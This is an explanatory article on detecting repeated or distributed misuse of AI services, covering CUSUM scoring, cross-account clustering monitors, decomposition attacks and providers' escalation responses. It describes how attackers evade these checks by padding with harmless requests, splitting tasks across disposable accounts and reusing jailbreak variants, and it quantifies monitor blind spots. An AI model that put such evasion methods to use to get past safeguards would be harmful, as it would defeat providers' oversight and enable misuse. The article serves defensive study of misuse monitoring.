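Here $x_t$ is the score of the latest request and $k$ is the allowance. The provider raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a limit, $h$. Suppose $k$ is 0.3, $h$ is 2 and the filter blocks requests that score 0.90 or higher. The table shows two accounts, one that sends a request the filter blocks and then only harmless ones, and another that sends seven borderline requests the filter allows.

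| Request | Score, one blocked request | Sum | Score, seven borderline requests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.10 (alarm) |

A log of verdicts would make the first account look worse. The CUSUM raises no alarm over that account's one block, but it does raise one about the other account, which the filter never blocked. It would also react quickly to account B, because every blocked request adds at least 0.60, so four in a row always set off the alarm. The owner of account C, who behaved the same way, would have set it off long before the forty-first attempt.

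The allowance $k$ should lie above the average score of ordinary use and below the average score during an attack. With $k$ at 0.3, a harmless request that scores 0.05 lowers the sum by 0.25, so three of them cancel out a blocked request that scores 0.95. Someone who sends three harmless requests after every forbidden one would never set off the alarm, even though the filter blocks a quarter of their requests. If $k$ is lowered to 0.1, the third blocked request sets off the alarm. But a toxicologist whose legitimate questions score 0.40 on average already sets off the alarm at about her twentieth question with $k$ at 0.3, and lowering $k$ to 0.1 brings that forward to about her seventh.

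The provider could instead base each account's $k$ on its usual scores. This would help the toxicologist, but it would also help an attacker whose requests have scored high from the start.

A higher limit $h$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. With $h$ at 1, the borderline account sets off the alarm at its fourth request, but so does anyone with two blocks in a row. With $h$ at 4, the alarm doesn't go off until the fourteenth borderline request. Raising $h$ is usually worthwhile because the delay grows roughly in proportion to $h$, while the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, provided that ordinary scores average less than $k$.

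Large services need a very long time between false alarms. If a million people each send 50 harmless requests a day, and one request in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, the provider gets 5,000 false alarms a day. The share of flagged accounts that are harmless also depends on how rare attackers are.

A setting that works for a short text may be useless for an account. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies a CUSUM within a single prompt, adding up how unpredictable each successive token is, to find text that an attacker generated by computer. Of the three values of $k$ tested, a negative one improved detection for all six language models. With a negative $k$, the sum tends to rise even when nothing unusual happens. A prompt can end before this matters, but an account that stays open long enough will set off the alarm.

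The ordinary CUSUM also stays the same between requests, however long the gap. If an account's sum is 1.8 when its owner stops using it, the sum is still 1.8 when they return a year later, and one borderline request triggers the alarm. A provider can avoid this by making the sum decrease over time as well.

### Whether the scores rise

For a given rate of false alarms, the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay, at least asymptotically. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out that this guarantee holds only if the amounts added to the sum average less than zero in ordinary use and more than zero once an attack begins. In the worked example, an attacker's scores must therefore average more than 0.3.

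In some tests, risk estimates do rise over the course of an attack. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to read an open model's internal state at each turn of a conversation and estimate the risk. It converted the estimates to log-odds, subtracted the average for harmless conversations, and added up the results with a CUSUM. On three collections of multi-turn attacks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave harmful help, and the system wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five filters that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, only after the model had complied, and they wrongly flagged 11.5% to 23.8% of harmless conversations.

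When the CUSUM is high but not conclusive, SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue. The researchers found that these simulations were the main reason for the early warnings, while the CUSUM mostly reduced false alarms. The false alarm rate was still 7% per conversation, so someone with ten harmless conversations would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary users, because the harmless conversations in the test covered the same topics as the attacks.

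Pratap and colleagues got a far worse result in August 2026. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open models and monitored them with a CUSUM. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak (12.1%) and in 523 of the 3,474 that did not (15.1%), so an alarm was slightly less likely when the attack succeeded.

The guarantee's condition did not hold, because each turn looked harmless and the scores stayed within the ordinary range. The sum therefore stayed near zero. A CUSUM can raise an alarm by adding up many small excesses, but these attacks produced hardly any. In the worked example, a person could send a thousand requests that each score 0.20, and the sum would never leave zero.

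The audit is weaker evidence against pressure signals than it appears. Half of the records came from a keyword scorer, which is easy to evade by rewording, and the published figures combine its results with those of a language-model scorer. Four turns is also very short for a method that relies on accumulation. With the worked example's settings, scores would have to average 0.80 to set off an alarm that quickly.

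The 15.1% also doesn't seem to be a false positive rate for ordinary users. The researchers call the 3,474 conversations "clean", but they count all 6,000 as attacks when calculating the attack success rate. The 3,474 therefore appear to be attacks that the models resisted, and a pressure signal should raise an alarm for those too. Counted this way, the monitor caught 829 of 6,000 attacks, or about 14%. This is still poor, and it doesn't show how often ordinary users would have set off the alarm.

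SafeDream and the audit used the same rule for adding up scores, so the difference probably comes mostly from the scores. The researchers trained and tested SafeDream's network on attacks from the same collections. Against an unfamiliar kind of attack, its scores might stay as flat as those in the audit.

### Rereading the whole conversation

A monitor can also reread the whole conversation after each step and judge it afresh, instead of adding up separate scores. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested lightweight monitors of this kind on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps. Pratap and colleagues cite a 93% success rate for this approach on its original benchmark. They think their own result differed because the steps in that benchmark looked more suspicious individually. The comparison is also loose because Pratap and colleagues added the CUSUM to the 2025 design.

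A newer benchmark suggests that what a monitor judges also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some read everything so far, and others read only the latest message. On split-up tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

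These monitors did even better, at about 99%, when a third party had hidden the harmful instruction in something the agent read, such as an email. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation instead of the agent's actions did barely better than chance on these attacks. This failure matters less for a pressure signal, because the user in such a case is usually a victim and the attack should not count against their account.

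The benchmark also tests timing, crediting an alarm only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. All the monitors did poorly at this on split-up tasks. An alarm that comes too late can't prevent that harm, but it can still show that the account deserves a closer look.

Rereading a conversation takes more computation than adding up scores. A monitor that rereads the conversation after each of its 100 messages processes 5,050 messages in total, compared with 100 for a monitor that scores each message once. Rereading also requires storing the text, whereas a CUSUM needs only one stored number per account, which is much easier to reconcile with privacy. A longer history does not always help. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors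 that were simply given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

### How much history to keep

An experiment on a different problem shows the effect of a longer memory most clearly. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tried to detect when a stream of attacks switches to a method the defender has not seen before. For each prompt and each known method, they calculated a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. A low p-value is evidence that the prompt came from another method.

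The persistence rule, Persist-3, averages this evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if the average, measured against whichever known method fits best, stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. It requires three steps because known methods tend to cross the threshold occasionally by chance, while new ones tend to stay above it. Each decision depends only on the last twelve prompts.

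Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches to a new method. A rival rule that accumulated evidence over the entire stream detected 64.8%, and neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams without a switch. When the researchers limited the rival to ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, which suggests that its lead came from its long memory. Persist-3's advantage is that it quickly stops counting old evidence against a stream, which someone who had asked about explosives out of curiosity months earlier would presumably prefer.

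This experiment can't show how well either rule would separate attackers from ordinary users, because every prompt in it was an attack. But it does support the condition that failed in the audit. Across eleven attack methods, the rate of detection depended almost entirely on how much the new method differed from the nearest known one (correlation 0.98). Methods that resembled a known one produced too little evidence to accumulate.

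When no single request in an attack looks suspicious, a provider may have to add up something other than suspicion. *Magnet* (2026) studies people who collect the parts of a harmful project across separate, innocent-looking sessions. It finds that monitors confined to one session miss these attacks, and that reducing the history to a single measure works badly because irrelevant material can obscure the signal. It recommends tracking what the user has already got the system to produce, whatever they seem to intend. A chemist and a poisoner might collect the same parts, so this record would measure the potential for harm better than it would measure pressure on the safeguards.

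Even this record is incomplete if it covers only one account. An attacker who can freely open new accounts can split a task into harmless-looking parts and give one to each account, as in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). Each account's total then stays low.

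## Linking attempts spread over many accounts

If the owner of account B had sent the same forty forbidden requests from twenty accounts, two from each, a per-account total would have missed them. The worked CUSUM example has an allowance of 0.3 and an alarm at 2, so two blocks can raise an account's sum to 1.4 at most. If the provider had added up the blocks across all of the person's accounts, the alarm would have gone off at the third or fourth block.

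Providers add up scores by account because they can see the account but not the actor, meaning the person or organisation behind the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another took its place. The case shows that a well-funded actor can treat accounts as disposable, but it is weak evidence of how often dangerous users spread their requests this way, because these companies wanted Claude's skills and not weapons recipes.

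One account can also carry requests from several actors. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), some of the fraudulent accounts Alibaba used also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key, the credential that identifies a customer's software to the service. A per-account total would have counted those attacks against the key's rightful owner.

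### From similar images to similar requests

The idea of searching for linked requests comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can still fool it by repeatedly changing an image slightly and watching the answers, which takes thousands of nearly identical queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored a compressed version of each account's queries and flagged a new query if it was too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Two standard attacks then triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections before they succeeded. Since the service would close the account at each detection, an attacker would need that many accounts. The most effective adapted attack they found reduced the number to 97. *Blacklight* (2020) sped up the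 comparison with short fingerprints of each query. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), *Blacklight* checked these fingerprints against one database for all accounts, so switching accounts no longer hid the pattern.

Similarity alone is a poor sign of an attack on a chatbot, because thousands of innocent people ask nearly the same question every day. A monitor also needs to measure how suspicious the similar requests are.

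### Adding up suspicion across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026), Davis Brown and colleagues built a monitor that uses both. They were responding to real cases such as a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks. To test the monitor, they built an automated attacker in which one AI model divides a hacking task among stronger AI agents in separate accounts, so that no agent sees the whole plan. The coordinating model solved about 37% of the hard test tasks this way and none of them alone.

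The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the average embedding of each cluster, a group of similar requests from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
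4. The monitor adds up the $k$ highest suspicion scores in the cluster, ignoring duplicates.
5. If the sum passes a threshold, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

If $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score in the cluster, $s_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on, the condition in the last step is

$$s_{(1)}+s_{(2)}+\dots+s_{(k)}>h$$

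The cluster must also contain $k$ earlier requests above a minimum score. A request can reach the second check regardless of its cluster if its own score is just below the threshold for outright refusal.

The method depends on graded scores. Suppose a filter refuses requests that score 0.90 or higher, and a monitor uses $k = 5$ and $h = 2.5$. Five accounts each send one piece of a task, and the pieces score 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. The filter allows all five, so a log of verdicts would contain only five passes, with no scores to add. The scores total 2.65, which exceeds $h$ and triggers a second check. To catch all five requests individually, the provider would have to lower the filter's threshold to 0.45, which would also refuse everyone else's requests that score that high.

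Counting only the highest scores keeps popular subjects from looking dangerous. Ten thousand recipe requests that score 0.02 each add up to 200, but the top five add up to only 0.1. Large clusters are still more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the first model wrongly gives one harmless request in a thousand a score above 0.5, a cluster of ten thousand will contain about ten such mistakes, enough to pass the threshold even when nobody is attacking. The second check then has to rule out an attack.

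The instructions for that check tell the model to treat the scores as hints, and to give more weight to a pattern repeated across several sessions than to one repeated within a single session. In the experiments, the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, did both the scoring and the second check, so the improvement came from more evidence rather than a stronger model. A provider could afford a stronger model for the second check, because few requests reach it.

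### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. The standard monitor in the comparison used the same model but judged each conversation separately.

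| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The gain is clearest in the last two rows. To catch 85% of campaigns, the clustering monitor would wrongly interrupt about 1,170 of the stream's 27,200 harmless conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the standard monitor.

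The researchers say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. These figures don't clearly show that, since the lead is 6 to 12 points at ten to one and about 11 points at a hundred to one. They do show that both monitors perform worse when attacks are rarer. In a smaller test on difficult tasks, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of attacks split across accounts, though it caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation. The standard monitor did much better in the main experiment, which suggests that the 20% is not typical.

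The clustering monitor was also faster, measured by how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal. At a hundred to one, the 99th percentile was 25.4 steps with clustering and 37.2 without, a reduction of about 32%. When a monitor missed a campaign, the researchers used the campaign's full length as the detection time. Both monitors missed far more than 1% of campaigns, so these two numbers probably depend heavily on how long the missed campaigns were. They are a weak guide to how quickly the monitor reacts to an attack it catches.

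Ordinary users would barely notice the extra work, because about 99% of requests need only the first score and a comparison with the clusters, which adds a negligible delay. The rest wait for the second check.

### Two months of attacks by testers

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and the clusters, which an outside attacker normally can't see.

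The researchers found two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster collected enough evidence for a timely check. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which raised the false positive rate. In response, they made the monitor search several nearby clusters for each request, remove duplicates and pass on only the most suspicious entries.

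The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the second check, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Because 29 is a small sample, a monitor that catches 90% of such sessions would still catch all 29 about 5% of the time.

The monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks because testers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different identities. The researchers had not expected this, since ordinary jailbreaks don't split up a task. The more related attempts had built up in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged a new one. A longer history within the same conversation helped only at first. Counting related attempts across sessions therefore measures persistence, a pressure signal, without identifying who is persisting. Forty rewordings of one request from twenty accounts would probably fall into one or a few clusters,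 even though each account would have only two blocked requests.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that monitors of this kind stop the leading attacks that work by repeated trial and error, but that attackers can defeat the monitors by adapting to them.

### From simulated traffic to a real service

In the simulated traffic, either one in 11 or one in 101 conversations was harmful. Attacks on a real service are far rarer, which makes false positives much more important. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them, however few attacks it faced. That rate is about fifteen times higher than the one Anthropic chose for its weapons classifiers, which it tuned to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats.

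The real rate could be higher still. The harmless conversations in the test were mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, and its rules counted hacking puzzles as forbidden. The researchers chose these rules for the experiment and acknowledge that the rules can block legitimate defensive work. A real service also has customers who do security work, and their requests look much more like attacks than those ordinary tasks do.

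With error rates like these, the monitor is better suited to choosing cases for review than to refusing requests. A wrong refusal interrupts someone immediately, while a wrong flag mostly takes up a reviewer's time. But nobody can read 14,700 conversations a day, and Pramod and colleagues point out that a provider can escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic, just as it can block only a small fraction. Reviewers can start with the highest sums and examine each cluster as a whole. If 14,700 flagged conversations belong to 300 clusters, a reviewer who recognises one cluster as a popular programming exercise can dismiss dozens of conversations at once.

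### When every piece is harmless

Clustering by meaning can also miss a project whose parts have little in common. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Given the battery question, an ordinary embedding model would match it with other questions about batteries before the one about sensors. They therefore trained a small model to recognise requests that serve the same hidden goal, and it did this better than much larger general-purpose models.

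*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea to block attacks without any information about accounts. It compares each request with all earlier ones and blocks it if it seems to serve the same harmful goal as any of them. It caught 77% of harmful goals while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Requiring three earlier matches instead of one reduced the share caught to 51%. TwinGate's false positive rate is not directly comparable with Brown's much higher one, because TwinGate's is per request and Brown's is per conversation.

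Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, later led a much harsher test of such systems. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 91 forbidden programming tasks that split into pieces a model would normally provide, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence could refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within these limits, TwinGate and a version of Brown's monitor stopped no attacks in the main test, and the best of the eight practical defences let through 97.6% of attacks.

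The defences failed even though they could identify the relevant requests. The version of Brown's monitor scored a request for one of the pieces above an unrelated request about 97% of the time, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing an attacker's request for a piece from an innocent person's request for the same one.

Sun and colleagues also proved that analysis of the requests alone cannot solve this problem. If three new accounts ask for pieces A, B and C, they may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will put the pieces together elsewhere. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records must treat the two cases the same way.

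The proof also gives the price of stopping such attacks. In the simplest case, attackers have one attempt, and each piece they need has one innocent request that the provider can't tell apart from theirs. Let $B$ be the number of innocent requests the provider is willing to refuse and $D$ the number it must refuse to stop every attack. The best achievable share of successful attacks is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

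The 91 tasks have 365 pieces, about four each. To stop a task, the provider must block at least one of its pieces, and it will refuse the matching innocent request just as often. $D$ is therefore 91, about a quarter of the innocent requests. If the provider is willing to refuse only 1% of them, or 3.65, even an ideal monitor lets 96% of attacks succeed.

The researchers also tested a monitor that had exact information about which piece each request would provide, and varied only whose requests it added together. With one record for the whole service, the monitor stopped every attack but refused an unacceptable 22% of the innocent requests for those pieces. With a separate record for each account, it refused no innocent requests but stopped no attacks.

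This is consistent with Brown's results. The pieces of Brown's attacks still looked slightly suspicious, so a monitor could combine those signs, whereas Sun and colleagues matched the pieces of their attacks with innocent requests to remove that difference. Their tasks and most of their innocent requests are artificial, and their version of Brown's monitor could read only the requests, not the agents' actions. It isn't known how many real attacks are this hard to tell from innocent use. An attack whose requests are indistinguishable from innocent ones puts no measurable pressure on the safeguards, however well the provider links the accounts.

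### What a shared memory costs

A monitor that links accounts needs an embedding of every request and a memory that covers the whole service's traffic, whereas the CUSUM keeps only one number per account.

Storage alone can be cheap. Chen and colleagues used 512 bytes per image, so the 10.8 million queries that one user could send to Google's image service in 100 hours would take up 5.5 gigabytes. They estimated that storing them would cost at most $0.14 per user per month.

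Searching the memory is harder, because the monitor has to do it for each request while the user waits. If the service has stored $N$ conversations, regrouping them all takes work proportional to $N^2$, and comparing a new request with each of them takes work proportional to $N$. Brown and colleagues compare the request only with the $M$ cluster averages. With 10 million conversations in 10,000 clusters, this takes a thousand times fewer comparisons. The memory their monitor needed grew in proportion to the number of clusters. But their streams contained only tens of thousands of conversations, and the more varied traffic of a large service would presumably need many more clusters. Each cluster also keeps excerpts of conversations for the second check, which reduces privacy.

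TwinGate compares each request with the whole history of requests, which it keeps in the memory of graphics processors to make the search fast enough. The researchers ran it on a server with four of these processors, each with 40 gigabytes, and used two of them for the history. If each request's embedding takes 2 kilobytes, one processor can hold about 20 million. A service that receives a billion requests a day would fill that processor's memory in about half an hour. The provider would then have to buy more processors or delete old requests sooner, and deleting them sooner helps patient attackers.

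### Strangers in the same cluster

A cluster can also group people who are acting independently. Suppose 300 students on a computer security course get the same assignment with the same deadline, and their questions about it score around 0.5. Any five of them would pass the threshold in the worked example, so the monitor could flag the class as a coordinated campaign.

Narrower clusters would separate more unrelated users, but they would also separate more of the requests that belong to one attack. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off for systems that flag queries for being too similar, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They derived upper limits on how many attacks such a system can detect at a given false positive rate. A provider can choose a better balance between detecting attacks and avoiding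 false positives, but it still has to trade one against the other.

The harm to the students depends on what the provider does with the cluster's score. Suppose an attacker with five accounts is working on the same subject as the class. If the provider adds the cluster's score to the total of every account in it, 300 of the 305 suspected accounts belong to students. It would be fairer to add to each account's total only the score of its own requests, and to treat the cluster as a reason to look for other signs that some of the accounts belong together.

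### Evidence from outside the text

Those other signs mostly come from how people use and pay for their accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced the three campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. The students might share a deadline and a university network, but they are unlikely to share a payment card. A provider should therefore look for several kinds of evidence before concluding that accounts have one owner.

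When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require people to verify their identity if it sees signs of abuse, and it bans the accounts of those who don't.

Identity checks and payment requirements also make new accounts more expensive. The best attack on Chen and colleagues' system needed 97 accounts, which would cost less than $10 at ten cents each and $1,940 at $20 each. The higher price would deter a casual attacker more than a company willing to open 24,000 accounts. These requirements also shut out some honest people who can't pay or don't want to show identification.

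An account's history can also help if innocent people tend to use familiar accounts and attackers use new ones. In the most favourable case that Sun and colleagues calculated, an ideal rule based on this difference stopped every first attempt while refusing about 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same pieces. But 37% of attacks succeeded when attackers could try twice, and 92% did when they could try sixteen times. A familiar account is therefore reassuring only if attackers lose something, such as time, money or access, when their attempts from new accounts fail.

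## Responses that rise with the pressure

An attacker's losses from a failed attempt depend on how the provider responds. A filter on its own treats the fortieth blocked attempt the same as the first. With an escalation ladder, the provider's responses become more severe as the pressure rises, from keeping a record to closing the account.

| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost to a harmless user |
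|---|---|---|
| Log the attempt | None at the time, but it leaves evidence | Some privacy |
| Delay the answer | Fewer attempts per hour | Waiting |
| Run an extra check | Disguised requests face another judge | Waiting and a few more wrongful blocks |
| Switch to a weaker model | Less useful help, even after a successful jailbreak | Worse work, perhaps without knowing why |
| Send a warning | The attempts are no longer unnoticed | Worry, but also a chance to explain |
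| Restrict access for a time | Days of work, or the price of a new account | Days of work |
| Have a person review the account | Someone may recognise the pattern | A stranger reads private conversations |
| Ban the account | The price of a new account | The service and perhaps the work stored there |

A provider doesn't have to use every step or follow this order. A single request for help with a biological weapon may justify immediate human review, while forty mildly improper requests may never justify more than a delay.

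Switching an account to a weaker model limits the harm even when the safeguards miss an attack. If the provider had switched account C after the tenth block, the answer that got through on the forty-first try would have been less useful. A delay would only have made C's owner wait longer for the same answer.

Because mistakes at different steps cost harmless users very different amounts, each step needs its own level of certainty. Let $p$ be the probability that an account belongs to an attacker, $H$ the harm a response prevents if it does, and $C$ the cost to the user if it doesn't, both compared with the next milder response. The response is worthwhile if

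$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose an extra check prevents 20 units of harm if the user is an attacker, but the wait causes 1 unit of harm if the user is harmless. The check is worthwhile if the odds that the user is an attacker are better than 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. If a ban prevents a further 500 units of harm but causes a harmless user a further 1,000, it is worthwhile only if the odds are better than 2 to 1, or about 67%. Nobody can measure these harms so precisely, but a single threshold for both decisions would be too high for the check or too low for the ban.

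### OpenAI's ladder

OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its models describes much of how its responses escalate. The rules currently cover suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI sorts requests into risk thresholds. If a developer's organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of times that counts as "repeatedly".

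OpenAI also has a milder response for individual users. Answers normally appear on the screen as the model writes them. When a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can run additional checks before the answer starts to appear. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it. Harmless users who are checked wait a little longer for their answers.

OpenAI can respond to one person inside another company's product only if the developer attaches a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to that person's requests. Suppose a tutoring app has 10,000 users and one of them keeps asking how to make a toxin. Without identifiers, OpenAI sees a single customer that keeps sending high-risk requests, and cutting off that customer would disconnect the other 9,999 users too. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers partly for this reason. Identifiers don't carry over automatically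 between OpenAI's interfaces, so an app that attaches them to text requests but not to image requests splits each person's record.

If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken the rules, it blocks their identifier completely, which it says it cannot currently undo. An individual can therefore lose access for good, while an organisation gets a warning and usually a week to react. The developer could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it could not easily tell a wrongly blocked user from one evading a block.

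The rules for cybersecurity are more lenient. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds may lose access temporarily. If the customer uses identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may restrict the whole organisation. Customers can ask for access back before "the 7-day period ends", which suggests that the restriction lasts seven days, whereas in the biology rules seven days is roughly how long the requests can continue before the restriction begins.

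OpenAI may also reject individual suspicious requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, probably because it has less history to examine later. This suggests that providers that keep less history have to rely more on each verdict, which may mean more wrongful blocks for customers who value their privacy.

The GPT-5.6 system card describes a longer list of responses, which covers both accounts on OpenAI's own products and developers' accounts. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask its owner to apply for verified access, or remove its access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. In more serious cases, OpenAI suspends or bans the account.

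Repetition can lead to these measures even when the subject also has legitimate uses. OpenAI's examples include repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack and repeated requests for practical biological help beyond what its policy allows. This is close to a persistence signal, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs repetition against the harmfulness of each request.

### Checks that depend on recent activity

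A person's recent activity already affects how OpenAI treats their next request. OpenAI tells GPT-5.6 users that either the current request or a high volume of recent risky ones can trigger additional safety checks. After a high volume of risky requests, the checks may run on every request the account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, even those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. The checks can also carry over from Codex to ChatGPT, so a developer who has been testing a firewall might later wait longer for answers to unrelated questions.

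Checking even the recipe makes sense because a skilled attacker's requests may look like recipes, and a provider that checks only suspicious requests would miss them. Checking every request from a few suspicious accounts takes far less computing power than checking every request from every account.

While they wait, users may see an offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model without these additional checks. OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user. The offer lets harmless users choose between speed and quality, and an attacker who accepts it gets weaker help.

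A measure of persistence may count people who are only following OpenAI's advice on blocked answers. If the request is allowed under its policies, OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower scope and less unnecessary detail. Someone who does this will send several versions of a blocked request, just as the owner of account B did. A provider could reduce the problem by counting a retry only if it asks for at least as much dangerous detail as the original.

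### Steering answers and matching severity

Anthropic can also steer Claude's answer instead of blocking it. If a classifier detects that someone may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the text that tells Claude how to behave. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from responding at all. A harmless user who receives a steered answer may still get most of what they wanted, but they may not realise that anything changed. An attacker can also try to jailbreak the steered model.

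Anthropic can also remove a single capability from an account. Before releasing a tool that let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in tests that the tool could help people send spam, so it added a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Those accounts could still use Claude for writing or programming. For repeated violations, Anthropic can issue warnings or, in severe cases, close the account.

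When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it let users whose conversations were interrupted by its weapons classifiers continue with Claude Sonnet 4, an older, weaker model that it considered less dangerous in that area. A single interrupted conversation triggered this fallback, regardless of the account's history, so a harmless user who set off a false alarm got lower-quality answers but could continue the conversation.

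The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies similarly tend to match the strength of the response to the severity of the threat. Responses range from changing an answer or ending a session to human review and, in severe cases, a report to law enforcement. The Forum lists systems that adjust their sensitivity based on a user's history as a promising research direction, though OpenAI's account-level checks already do something like this.

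### Lessons from firewalls and logins

Web firewalls have used graded scores for years. The OWASP Core Rule Set, a free set of rules from a security non-profit, checks each request to a website for signs of an attack. By default, a critical sign adds 5 points to the request's anomaly score, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2, and the firewall blocks the request at 5 points. One critical sign is therefore enough to block a request, and weaker signs that wouldn't block it alone can do so together, such as a warning and a notice.

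The score resets to zero with each request, so it measures the intensity of a single request, not persistence across several. The project's advice on introducing a threshold is more useful. It recommends that operators start with a very high threshold, study the false alarms, correct the rules that cause them and lower the threshold in stages. Operators can also run stricter rules that only write to the log. An AI provider could likewise spend a month calculating what its ladder of responses would have done to each account before using it to restrict anyone.

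Login systems have to deal with attackers who keep guessing passwords. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guideline SP 800-63B generally limits an account to 100 failed attempts in a row. It also suggests waits that grow as failures add up, for example from 30 seconds to an hour.

Growing waits would barely affect the student with account A, but they work only against fast, automated attacks. Suppose the wait starts at 30 seconds and doubles after each block until it reaches an hour. The student waits 30 seconds, while someone who wants a forty-first attempt as soon as possible waits about 34 hours in total. But if the owner of account B spreads forty attempts evenly over a week, the attempts are about four hours apart, so the waits would not delay any of them.

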